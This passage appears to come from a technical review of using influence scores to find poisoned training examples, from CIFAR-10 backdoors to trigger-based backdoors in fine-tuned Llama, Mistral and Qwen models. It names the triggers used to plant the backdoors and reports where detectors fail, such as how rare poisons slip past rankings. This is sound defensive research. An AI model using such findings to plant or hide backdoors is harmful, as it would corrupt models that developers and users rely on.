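$$\min_\beta \; \sum_m \Big(y_m - \sum_i \beta_i X_{mi}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

This is the LASSO, a regression whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. With unlimited models and no penalty, each $\beta_i$ would be proportional to the example's average marginal effect. If only a small number $k$ of the $N$ training examples matter, the penalty makes the fit possible with fewer than $N$ models, and the required number grows in proportion to $k \log N$.

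4. Add a dummy column for each example, drawn in the same random way but with no connection to the training subsets. Flag a real example only if its weight is large compared with those of the dummies.

Using the dummies in the last step reduces the number of clean images wrongly flagged as poisons. In the test with 20 poisons, it raised precision from 79.9% to 95.3% but lowered recall from 64.0% to 58.8%. The regression also improves precision. In the test with 50 poisons, precision was 88.3% with the regression and no dummies, but 28.5% at the same recall when Lin and colleagues instead compared the average score of models with and without each image.

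The table gives the results for images. "Fine-tuned" means that the full model was trained briefly on each subset, so that it forgot some of what it had learned from the omitted examples. The numbers of models come from the paper's formula, except for ImageNet's, which the paper gives directly.

| Dataset | Poisoned | Training on each subset | Precision | Recall | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
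| CIFAR-10, a tenth of the images | 10 Poison Frogs images of 4,960 | Last layer only | 96.1% | 100% | about 980 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 images of 49,970 | From scratch | 95.3% | 58.8% | about 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 images of 49,970 | Fine-tuned | 99.0% | 64.8% | about 15,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 images of 50,000 | From scratch | 96.9% | 54.4% | about 12,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 images of 50,000 | Fine-tuned | 97.5% | 87.1% | about 18,700 |
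| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 10 writers of 3,578 | From scratch | 100% | 78.9% | about 1,900 |
| ImageNet | 5 web sources of 5,025 | Fine-tuned | 100% | 78.0% | 739 |

The method could tell attacks apart. Lin and colleagues put three triggers into one CIFAR-10 training set, each on 20 images. Starting from a prediction that one trigger had changed, they found that attack's poisons with a precision of at least 96% and a recall between 65.5% and 89.5%.

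But on CIFAR-10 with a visible trigger, the method missed between 13% and 46% of the poisons. Those may be enough to keep the backdoor working, but this was not tested by retraining without the flagged images. The ImageNet and EMNIST figures count whole groups of images from the same web source or writer. These groups are easier to find because each contributes many poisons.

The method is slow because it needs so many models. In the test with 50 poisons, training one from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training 12,500 one after another would take about 16 days. Fine-tuning took 7.9 seconds per model, or about 41 hours for 18,700. But fine-tuning adds noise, and in the test with 20 poisons, about 2,500 fine-tuned models gave a recall of only 0.8%. The defender can reuse the same models for any later bad prediction. The right number of models depends on $k$, which Lin and colleagues knew because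 they had planted the poisons themselves.

### A different trigger for every class

In the most recent of these tests, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 50 images from each of the ten classes. They gave each class its own trigger, a random 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in the bottom right corner, and changed the label of each triggered image to the next class. The attack worked almost every time and did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

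They used 100 triggered test images as targets. For each target, only the 50 poisons from the same original class counted as correct. They measured recall among the 50 top-ranked images, so a perfect ranking scores 1. They also measured mean reciprocal rank, the average over targets of 1 divided by the rank of the first poison. It is 1 if a poison always ranks first and 0.5 if the first poison always ranks second.

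| Method | What it compares | Recall in top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients, with a correction for curvature | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| GradDot | Gradient similarity at the final weights | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| KronInfluence | Influence function with EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| RepSim | Activations in the last hidden layer | 0.985 | 1.000 |
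| InfoGain | Uncertainty removed by training on the chosen images alone | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoLoss | Uncertainty added by removing the chosen images | 1.000 | 0.999 |

TRAK and GradDot had the same recall as chance, and KronInfluence put about three of the 50 poisons in its top 50. This confirms the 2022 result with a newer approximation of the Hessian and more poisons for each trigger. The reciprocal ranks are more encouraging, because a defender who inspects images from the top of KronInfluence's list would often find a poison early. One poison may be enough if the defender notices the pattern and searches for it.

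The search probably covered only the 5,000 or so images with one label, which would make it easier than a search through all 50,000. Choosing 50 images at random from all 50,000 would give a recall of about 0.001, a tenth of the figure reported for random selection, while choosing them from 5,000 would roughly match that figure. Tailor and colleagues also searched within one label in another CIFAR-10 experiment in the paper. A defender could do the same, since the poisons carry the label that the model wrongly predicts.

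InfoLoss, their main score, measures how much less certain the model would be about the target input without a training example. The final weights of a network have no uncertainty attached, so Tailor and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around those weights and treat the weights as uncertain. If $v$ is the variance of the approximation's output on the target input, and $v_{-i}$ is the variance after removing example $i$, the score is

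$$\mathrm{InfoLoss}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{v_{-i}}{v}.$$

InfoLoss depends on how the output responds to the weights but, unlike an influence function, not on how wrong the model is about the training example. In the earlier model with four training examples, if the label noise has a variance of 1, the variance on the triggered input is 4/11. It rises to 4/7 without one poison, but only to 3/8 without one clean example. A poison therefore scores 0.226 and a clean example 0.015, a ratio of about 15, compared with about three under the influence function. With ten identical poisons, where the influence function gave the clean examples larger values, InfoLoss still gives 0.049 to each poison and 0.004 to each clean example.

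After choosing the highest-scoring example, Tailor and colleagues remove it from the calculation and score the rest again. This helps with copies. In the model with two poisons, the second scores 0.424 after the first is removed. But the score has no sign, so it can't distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

RepSim makes it harder to credit the result to the information theory, because it found 98.5% of the poisons using only the cosine between two sets of activations. This may work because the network relies on the trigger to reach the wrong answer, so its last hidden layer responds nearly the same way to every image with that trigger. Representer Point Selection also compares those activations, but it multiplies the similarity by a weight for each training example. Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that it failed on CIFAR-10 at its usual setting, and they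 traced the failure to these weights, which made the method choose many of the same images for unrelated predictions.

The setup of the comparison also favored the new scores. Tailor and colleagues tuned a noise setting for them on held-out data but set KronInfluence's damping by a standard rule. They also ran TRAK on one model, although its designers intended it to combine several. TRAK worked well in their other CIFAR-10 experiment, where they removed between 200 and 1,200 top-ranked training images for each of 100 clean test images and retrained. Removing TRAK's choices changed the predictions almost as often as removing those of the new scores. A method can therefore find the images that support an ordinary prediction and still miss the ones that create a backdoor.

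### Redundancy, non-convexity and chance

Redundancy among the poisons, as in the model with four examples, is the best-supported explanation for why leave-one-out scores fail. Experiments with random subsets support it in real networks. When Lin and colleagues included every image with a probability of 50%, recall in the test with 50 poisons fell to 3.2%, because the roughly 25 poisons left in each subset were still plenty for the attack. An inclusion rate of 20%, which left about ten poisons on average, worked well in that test but badly in the test with 20 poisons, where it would leave only about four. With 20 poisons, a rate of 40%, which leaves about eight, did better on average than 60%. An individual poison seems to become detectable when the number remaining is close to the minimum that the attack needs.

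However, redundancy cannot explain why GradDot failed, since gradient similarity does not lower a poison's score when the training set contains other copies of it. The three weak methods in the 2026 test all depend on the model's error on the training example, which is small once the model has learned a poison. RepSim, InfoGain and InfoLoss do not use that error. This difference could explain the weak results, although the methods differ in other ways too.

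Karthikeyan and Søgaard blame non-convexity as well as redundancy. In their view, a leave-one-out effect makes sense only if training has a single best solution, because otherwise a small change can lead to a different solution. This is a good reason to distrust scores from one model, but non-convexity isn't needed to explain missed poisons. The model with four examples has a single optimum, and its poisons still masked each other's influence.

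Some influence scores depend heavily on a model's random starting weights. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained pairs of models on clean MNIST images, changing only those weights, and compared the influence of every training image in the two models. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.02 for influence functions and 0.04 for actual leave-one-out retraining, compared with 0.78 for TracIn from checkpoints and 0.96 for gradient cosine. They inverted the Hessian exactly, so the low correlation for influence functions did not come from a poor approximation of the inverse. Small changes in the damping also changed the influence-function scores a lot.

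Averaging over models helped the scores that were already fairly stable. The correlation between TracIn scores was 0.81 for pairs of single models and 0.94 for averages over two separate groups of 20 models. For influence functions, the correlation stayed close to zero, which casts doubt on their success in the MNIST poisoning test. That test averaged over 100 poisons and 100 target images, which could cancel errors that would ruin the ranking of individual images. Stable scores can also fail to identify poisons. The averaged Representer Point Selection scores were among the most stable on CoMNIST, with a correlation of 0.94, but they did not separate the poisons.

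In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) confirmed the instability by training a network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the positions of the first two images of a 1 in the data order. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

They also object to averaging across training runs as the remedy. Suppose that removing one example always changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another changes it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both have the same average effect, but a developer who retrains once will probably notice only the first.

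Their alternative treats influence as a statistical test. After each pass through the data, they calculate the gradient similarity between the target input and a random batch that includes the suspected example, and then do the same for a batch without it. They also subtract the values from a second model to reduce the dependence between successive measurements. This gives two collections of numbers from one main training run. They choose a threshold to tell the collections apart and count the mistakes:

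$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of each collection on the wrong side of the threshold, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. $\mu$ is 0 if half of each collection is on the wrong side, and about 2 if 16% of each is. The final score is the value of $\mu$ furthest from zero over all thresholds.

Panda and colleagues tested the method for image classifiers on mislabelled images, not on a backdoor. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, it found the errors about as well as TracIn. For their poisoning test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 with answers biased against Joe Biden. More than 60% of the biased examples were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The scores also varied 64% less, relative to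 their size, over three training runs. The ranking is clearly better than a random one, which would put 20% of the poisons in the top fifth, but a defender would still have a long list to check.

Over five random seeds, the recall of GradDot and TRAK on CIFAR-10 stayed close to chance, with a standard error of 0.002, so bad luck in a single run doesn't explain the 2026 failure. Tailor and colleagues scored each model separately from its final weights, so they did not test whether earlier checkpoints or averaging over models, which helped TracIn in 2021, would have improved the ranking.

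## Does it work on fine-tuned language models?

It can work, but the result depends on the influence score and on how the defender measures the model's bad output. In the most favourable test, TracIn ranked most poisons near the top for an 8-billion-parameter model, while three other gradient-based scores did little better than chance. Representation similarity, which did well on images, has given both excellent and poor results on language models.

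### One trigger, then five

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode". Different versions of the dataset had one, three or five triggers, with 300 training examples for each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the influence scores needed gradients only for the added weights.

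They compared gradient similarity with two influence functions that approximate the inverse Hessian in different ways. LiSSA estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeated multiplication, while DataInf inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the inverses. They also tested representation similarity, using the last layer's activations at the final token (a token is a word or part of a word). For each triggered test input, they counted how many of the 300 top-ranked training examples had the same trigger. The table gives the average share, first for Llama 2 and then for Mistral.

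| Method | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 73% / 73% | 21% / 28% | 25% / 19% |
| LiSSA | 73% / 73% | 24% / 28% | 25% / 19% |
| DataInf | 76% / 79% | 35% / 28% | 27% / 18% |
| Representation similarity | 100% / 98% | 99% / 95% | 91% / 89% |

The gradient-based scores look useful with one trigger, but the training set apparently contained as many refusals as triggered examples, so a random choice would already reach 50%. With five triggers, chance would be about 17%, and the results for Mistral were barely above that.

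The count is also strict, because a training example with a different trigger counts as a miss even though it is a poison a defender would want to find. A score that picked out triggered examples perfectly but did not distinguish between triggers would get 33% with three triggers and 20% with five, which is close to the figures in the table. So the drop may come as much from mixing up triggers as from failing to find poisons.

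A second experiment avoids this problem because it has no triggers. Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 harmless ones, and training on this mix made Llama 2 comply with 90% of the harmful test requests. They then checked how often the top-ranked training example was a harmful one. On Llama 2, this happened for at most 7% of the test requests under any gradient-based score, compared with 8% expected from picking at random. On Mistral, it happened for between 10% and 21%. For one answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first.

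Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral. A defender could use it to find one harmful example and recognise the problem, but deleting the top 20 would have left most of the harmful data in Mistral's training set.

### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's loss curves strongly in only a few directions, so after damping, the inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the influence function reduces to gradient similarity. The results fit this argument, since LiSSA and gradient similarity differ by a tenth of a percentage point in most of the trigger tests.

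This argument is incomplete because training gradients tend to lie in the few strongly curved directions, where the damped inverse is far from a multiple of the identity. LiSSA also ran for only ten iterations, so its result may have stayed close to its starting point, the plain gradient. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate inverse Hessian would have helped.

They also point to convergence as a factor. As fine-tuning went on, the accuracy of the gradient-based scores rose and fell, while the accuracy of representation similarity stayed high. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the choice of checkpoint changed which bad examples ranked highest.

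Their last and most basic objection is that influence functions rely on changes in the parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data did, 0.13 in their measure. Yet the harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers by only 0.24 percentage points, while the harmful data raised it by about 91. But an influence function multiplies the parameter shift by the target gradient, so two shifts of equal length can get very different scores if their directions differ. The comparison therefore shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour, which is a weaker claim than theirs.

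### Choosing which output to measure

Three of the same researchers returned to the problem in September 2026. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that many disagreements between influence scores come from differences in what the scores estimate. Any such score depends on three choices: the number used to measure the model's behaviour, the change made to the training data, and the way the model is assumed to retrain after that change. They write the influence of training example $z_i$ on target input $z_t$ as

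$$I(z_t, z_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(z_t;\theta_i) - B(z_t;\hat\theta)\big].$$

Here $B$ measures behaviour, $\hat\theta$ is the actual model's parameter vector, and $\theta_i$ is the parameter vector that results from the change to $z_i$ and the assumed retraining. The expectation is over any randomness in training. Leave-one-out scores and gradient similarity differ in the last two choices, so they can disagree even when both are computed exactly.

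The choice of $B$ gets the least attention, because most methods simply use the loss on the target input. In the logistic regression experiment on clothing images, Li and colleagues varied only $B$ and compared the exact rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.75 between the loss and the margin over the strongest competing class, but only 0.41 between the loss and the logit, the model's raw score for one class. Unlike the logit, the loss also falls when the other classes' scores fall.

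Li and colleagues prove that if one measure always rises when another does, both produce the same exact rankings for a given target. For example, a defender who uses the probability of the attacker's answer instead of its log-probability will get the same ranking.

### A backdoor in science questions

The main backdoor test used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned for two epochs on 5,000 examples from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. In 500 of these, the question opened with "Review Set" and ended with a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note but opened with "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The note therefore worked as a trigger only when the question opened with "Review Set", and a search for the note alone would return as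 many harmless examples as poisoned ones.

The poisoned examples kept the correct explanation but gave the wrong answer. When the question is whether a mug or a gorilla is alive, the poisoned response correctly explains that a mug is not a living thing and then answers "mug". After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the triggered questions in the "Review Set" context, and its accuracy on harmless questions was about 94%.

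Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by their influence on triggered questions paired with the attacker's answer, using four measures of the output in turn. Response loss averages the loss over every token of the response, and explanation loss covers only the explanation. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the answer letter, and the answer margin subtracts the score of the strongest competing letter. The table shows the AUPRC for each combination, averaged over three training runs. A random ranking scored 0.105 because about a tenth of the examples were poisons.

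| Score | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

The explanations account for much of the difference between columns. If a response has 40 tokens and only the answer letter is wrong, that letter contributes one fortieth of the average loss. The rest of the target gradient comes from writing an ordinary science explanation, which the model also learned from thousands of clean examples. Measuring only the answer letter removes this noise.

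All four scores improved when Li and colleagues measured the answer, but three stayed poor, so the difference between rows has another cause. Most likely, the model had fitted the poisons by the end of training and their gradients had shrunk, as in the image experiments, but TracIn also used gradients from earlier checkpoints.

The ranking also depended on using the right input and output. When Li and colleagues removed the trigger from the questions or used the correct answer as the target, no gradient-based method scored above 0.309. With triggered questions and the correct answer, TracIn scored 0.061 on the answer logit, which is below chance. This is expected because TracIn's influence values are signed, and the poisons oppose the correct answer, so they move to the bottom of the list.

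### What happened after removal and retraining

To check whether the top-ranked examples caused the backdoor, Li and colleagues deleted the top 500 from each ranking and retrained the model.

| Ranking used | Poisons among the 500 | Harmless examples with the trigger | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
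| TracIn, response loss | 50% | 3% | 56.3% |
| Representation similarity | 49% | 21% | 56.8% |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 22% | 6% | 79.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of the poisons | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |

The two best rankings removed the backdoor as completely as deleting exactly the poisoned examples would have, and clean accuracy barely changed. The answer-margin ranking left about 125 of the 500 poisons in the data. Goel and colleagues had to delete at least 80% of the poisons in their image experiments before retraining helped, so this backdoor seems to have needed more poisons to survive, or TracIn found the ones that mattered most. Li and colleagues deleted exactly as many examples as they had planted, but a real defender could not know that number and would have to decide how many to delete.

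Some of the averages hide large differences between the three runs. After the examples selected by representation similarity were deleted, attack success had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, which suggests that the backdoor nearly vanished in one run and survived in the others. With response loss, the top 500 examples from LESS contained only 11% of the poisons, about as many as a random selection, but average attack success still fell to 62% after their deletion, with a standard deviation of 29 points. A retrained model may occasionally fail to learn the backdoor for reasons unrelated to the deleted examples, so a single run in which the backdoor disappears is weak evidence that the ranking was good.

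### Other models, and the trouble with representation similarity

Li and colleagues repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the AUPRC for each.

| Model | Attack success before removal | TracIn, response loss | TracIn, answer logit | Gradient similarity, answer logit | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.492 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.246 | 0.855 | 0.260 | 0.258 |
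| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.115 | 0.464 | 0.448 | 0.626 |

Measuring the answer helped TracIn on all three models. But on Llama, where the attack was weaker, TracIn lost most of its lead over gradient similarity and did worse than representation similarity. It also flagged 19% of the harmless triggered examples on Llama, compared with 0.1% on Qwen.

Representation similarity had been almost perfect in the 2024 trigger tests, probably because every training example with the trigger was a poison, so finding inputs that resembled the target was enough. In the ScienceQA test, half of the examples with the trigger were harmless. Representation similarity compares activations and ignores whether the training answer is right, so it selected harmless triggered examples about twice as often as a random ranking would.

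A related experiment supports this explanation. Li and colleagues gave 500 ScienceQA examples a wrong answer without adding any trigger, and representation similarity found them no better than chance, with an AUPRC of 0.100. The AUPRC rose to 0.984 when they weighted the similarity by how the training loss and the target measure respond to the model's outputs, which makes the score depend on the answers. The result also depended on the layer, and the same weighted score reached only 0.320 with activations from the last layer.

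No single measure of the output suits every problem. In another version of the experiment, Li and colleagues kept the answers but replaced the explanations with ones from other questions. Gradient similarity then scored 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. When they looked for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. A defender who sees a wrong answer after a normal explanation has a good reason to measure the answer. The choice is harder when the bad output is a page of harmful instructions with no single wrong token, as in the 2024 tests. Li and colleagues did not rerun those tests with a different measure.

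### Inverting the meaning of the test inputs

These experiments all began with a known bad output. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025), by a researcher outside that group, tests a method for finding poisons without knowing the trigger. The method compares each training example's influence before and after changing the meaning of the test inputs. A clean positive review helps the model recognise other positive reviews, so its influence should change sign when the test reviews become negative. A poison teaches the model to link a trigger to a label whatever the rest of the text means, so its influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

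Li tested this on the "James Bond" attack with T5-small, a language model much smaller than the ones above. The training set had 50,000 examples, including 1,000 poisons. Li computed each training example's average influence on 100 test inputs, then added "Sorry, NOT" to the start of each input and "!!!" to the end, and recomputed the averages. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons, giving a precision of 3.5% compared with 2% for random selection.

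Even this result relied on some knowledge of the attack, because Li chose the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of poison keywords. The attack was also weak. Over 32 test tasks, the poisoned model classified 64.4% of the inputs as positive, compared with 62.1% for a model trained on clean data, so the poisoned model may have learned little from the poisons that the scores could detect.

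To improve precision, Li combined six changes to the test inputs. Two change individual words, by adding "Not:" or substituting antonyms. Two rephrase the sentence, as a paraphrase or a negative question, and two change its grammar, by inserting a negation or reordering clauses. One rule then flags the training examples whose influence varies most across the six versions. A second rule uses voting to flag examples that rank as suspicious under several kinds of change.

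On 1,000 movie-review sentences with 33 poisons, the variance rule found all 33 with a precision of 66%, and the voting rule found 91% of them with no false alarms. When Li set the detection thresholds on two kinds of change and tested them on the third, average precision was 79% and recall 96%. Scoring these 1,000 sentences took up to four hours on one data-centre GPU, even though the model was small.

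The voting rule's 100% precision is the highest in any of these language-model tests, but the reasoning behind the combined method is unclear. The original idea was that a poison's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the variance rule flags the examples whose influence changes most. Some of the six changes, such as paraphrasing a sentence or reordering its clauses, keep its meaning. A clean example's influence should therefore flip under some changes and hold steady under others, giving it a high variance too. The rule may be detecting something else about the poisons in this small dataset, and it needs testing on another attack before a defender relies on it.

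Li also tried the single-change version on mathematics problems. In the poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set, "James Bond" replaced people's names and "James Bond always wins." replaced the answer. Li fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and measured influence on the first 100 test problems, regardless of whether they contained the trigger.

| Examples flagged, from the top | Poisons among them | Precision |
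|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% |

A defender who read the first ten examples would see the same odd sentence six times and could search for the rest. Li instead deleted the top 100 and retrained. The new model did not produce the sentence, and its accuracy was unchanged. This is surprising because the dataset has about 7,500 training problems, and most of the poisons must have remained. Without a comparison run that deletes 100 random examples, it is hard to tell whether the 15 deleted poisons were the important ones or the second training run just happened not to learn the attack.

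The combined method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. A simple cut-off on the influence scores found every poisoned example, but with a precision of 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, the cut-off must have flagged about 85% of the training set.

Pairwise influence compares more favourably with Wan and colleagues' loss filter, which takes much less compute. In Li's T5-small experiment, after ten epochs, none of the 1,000 highest-loss examples was poisoned. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that the filter works less well as training continues.

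### A second filter for poisoned summaries

Some attacks have no trigger. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied such attacks on models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The attacker alters some of the training summaries, but not the documents, so that the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. They tested four kinds of alteration: reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact, and skewing how the summary describes a demographic group.

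Their defence uses influence only to shorten the list of suspects. It has three steps:

1. Compute each training pair's average influence on the loss for 1,000 clean validation documents with DataInf, and keep the 20% with the largest absolute values.
2. Run four automatic checks on this group, one for each kind of alteration. For example, a sentiment classifier looks for negative documents with positive summaries, and another model checks whether the summary's facts follow from the document.
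3. Flag any pair that fails at least one check, then take a few training steps that raise the model's loss on the flagged pairs, to undo what it learned from them.

Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models, from T5-small to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, on six datasets with 5,000 to 30,000 training pairs. When they poisoned 10% of the pairs, the top 20% by influence contained 71% to 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack, so about 35% to 43% of the pairs in that group were poisons. After the second filter, they report 86% to 96% precision and 84% to 94% recall.

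The recall figures can't be right if they cover all the poisons. The second filter checks only the top 20% of the influence ranking, which for Vicuna and demographic bias holds at most 71% of the poisons, yet the reported recall is 84%. If recall instead means the share of poisons in the top 20% that the checks caught, overall recall would be about 60% for Vicuna and demographic bias and 80% in the best case. The same problem affects the test of an attacker who spreads the poisons evenly over the ranking. Reported recall falls from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the top 20% would then hold only about a fifth of the poisons.

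The test also doesn't show how much influence contributes. A defender could skip the gradients and run only the four checks on all 30,000 pairs, but Thota and Nilizadeh don't compare their method with this one. Filtering by influence should improve precision by removing clean pairs that happen to fail a check, but it also removes at least 14% of the poisons. The checks also match the four attacks exactly, so an attack with a different aim, such as omitting one company's name from every summary, might pass all of them.

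The first step needs clean documents, which a defender with an untrusted dataset may lack. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest using training pairs with low influence instead, but computing influence already requires a set of documents to measure it on.

Despite these problems, the ranking was clearly better than chance for poisons without a trigger, and remained so on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. DataInf did better here than in the 2024 tests, where it put harmless examples first, but the tasks differed. This time it only had to place poisons in the top fifth of the list, and the ranking used absolute values, so it did not matter whether the poisons helped or hurt the clean validation documents.

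### Rare poisons, pretraining data and larger models

Most of these experiments poisoned a large share of the training data. The share was 10% in the ScienceQA test and the main summarisation test, and apparently half or more in the 2024 trigger tests. Li's experiments went down to 1%. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples for the "James Bond" attack, which could be well under 0.1% of a large instruction dataset.

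A ranking that works when 10% of the examples are poisoned may be of little use when 0.1% are. In the ScienceQA test, TracIn's top 500 included about 78 of the 4,500 clean examples, or 1.7%. At the same error rates, a defender with 50 poisons in a dataset of 50,000 would find 42 of them along with about 870 false alarms, a precision of under 5%. The error rates might also change, since the influence would be split among fewer poisons but the model may learn the trigger less strongly. Panda and colleagues' results with 50 biased instructions suggest that a long list of suspects is realistic.

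None of the four studies looked for poisons in pretraining data. Souly and colleagues installed backdoors with 250 pretraining documents, which a defender would have to find among far more clean ones. Influence is also easier to compute for fine-tuning with LoRA, because the gradients cover only the added weights, while pretraining changes every parameter.

The largest model in the four studies had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the ScienceQA test had 9 billion. Li notes that researchers at Anthropic have computed influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters to study how models generalise, but they did not test whether the scores could find planted poisons.

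## Can poisons be found without a known bad prediction?

A backdoored training set already contains examples of the bad prediction, because each poison pairs a triggered input with the answer the attacker wants. Any poison could therefore serve as the target input for finding the rest. All-pairs influence uses every training example as a target in turn, because the defender doesn't know which ones are poisons. The defender then looks for a group whose members raise the model's scores for one another's labels.

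In published tests, this approach weakened or removed backdoors that other detectors missed. But clean examples also support one another, and can do so more strongly than poisons do.

### Building the influence graph

Sun and colleagues proposed the most direct version of the idea, the influence graph, in 2021. They argue that a model learns one specific link between the trigger and the attacker's label, but learns more general patterns from clean data. Removing one poison should therefore change the model's output on another poison more than removing one clean example changes its output on another clean example.

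They compute an influence function for every pair of training examples, in both directions:

$$I(z_i,z_j) = -\nabla F_{y_j}(z_j)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here $F_{y_j}(z_j)$ is the model's score for the label that $z_j$ has in the training set, whether or not that label is right. A positive value means that training on $z_i$ raises this score, so $z_i$ supports $z_j$. The two directions usually differ because one example may have a larger loss gradient than the other. Sun and colleagues average them to get one edge weight for each pair:

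$$w_{ij} = \frac{I(z_i,z_j) + I(z_j,z_i)}{2}$$

The training examples and these edges form the influence graph. The suspects are the group $G$ of $k$ examples with the highest average edge:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{|G|=k}\; \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in G}} w_{ij}$$

The defender has to choose the group size $k$ in advance. Otherwise, the best group would always be the two examples joined by the strongest edge, since adding a third can't raise the average.

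### A score for single words

Many text triggers are single words, and in a long sentence the effect of one word on the score may be hard to see. For text, Sun and colleagues therefore measure how much training on $z_i$ changes the model's sensitivity to each word of $z_j$. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient of $F_{y_j}$ with respect to that embedding shows how strongly the word affects the score. The influence of $z_i$ on word $w$ is the change in this gradient:

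$$I(z_i,w) = \left\| \big(\nabla_\theta\nabla_w F_{y_j}(z_j)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i) \right\|_2$$

The expression inside the bars is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and its length is the word's score. The influence of $z_i$ on $z_j$ is the highest score of any word in $z_j$.

A length is never negative, so this version can't distinguish support from opposition. In the earlier four-example model, a clean example and a poison oppose each other, with an ordinary edge of −0.050. If the model's two features stood for two words, the word-level edge between those examples would be +0.107, not far below the 0.124 between the two poisons.

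### Searching for the group

There are too many possible groups to check them all. The number of ways to choose 500 examples from 50,000 has more than 1,200 digits. Sun and colleagues state that finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. To see why it is NP-hard, suppose every edge were either 0 or 1. A group with an average of 1 would then be a clique, a set in which every member is joined to every other, and finding a clique of a given size is a standard NP-hard problem.

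They use two approximate searches instead, both of which take time that grows with the cube of the dataset's size. Greedy search builds one group:

1. Start with the two examples joined by the strongest edge.
2. Add the example whose edges to the current members have the highest total.
3. Repeat the second step until the group has $k$ members.

If the strongest edge in the graph joins two clean examples, both end up among the suspects, because the search never drops a member. Agglomerative search delays choosing suspects. It starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average edge. Once a group has at least $k$ members, the search stops merging and removes any excess examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least.

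### Results on images and text

Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, trained a 32-layer network, removed the suspected examples and retrained from scratch. The pixel attack added a small pattern as its trigger, and the semantic attack used a feature that already appears in some images. The input-aware attack made a different trigger for each image, and the mixing attack blended two images. Three of the four rival defences look for unusual groups in the network's activations. The fourth, COSIN, is an earlier influence method by Hammoudeh and Lowd.

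The table gives attack success after retraining, with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Attack | No defence | Best rival | Greedy | Agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.934 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
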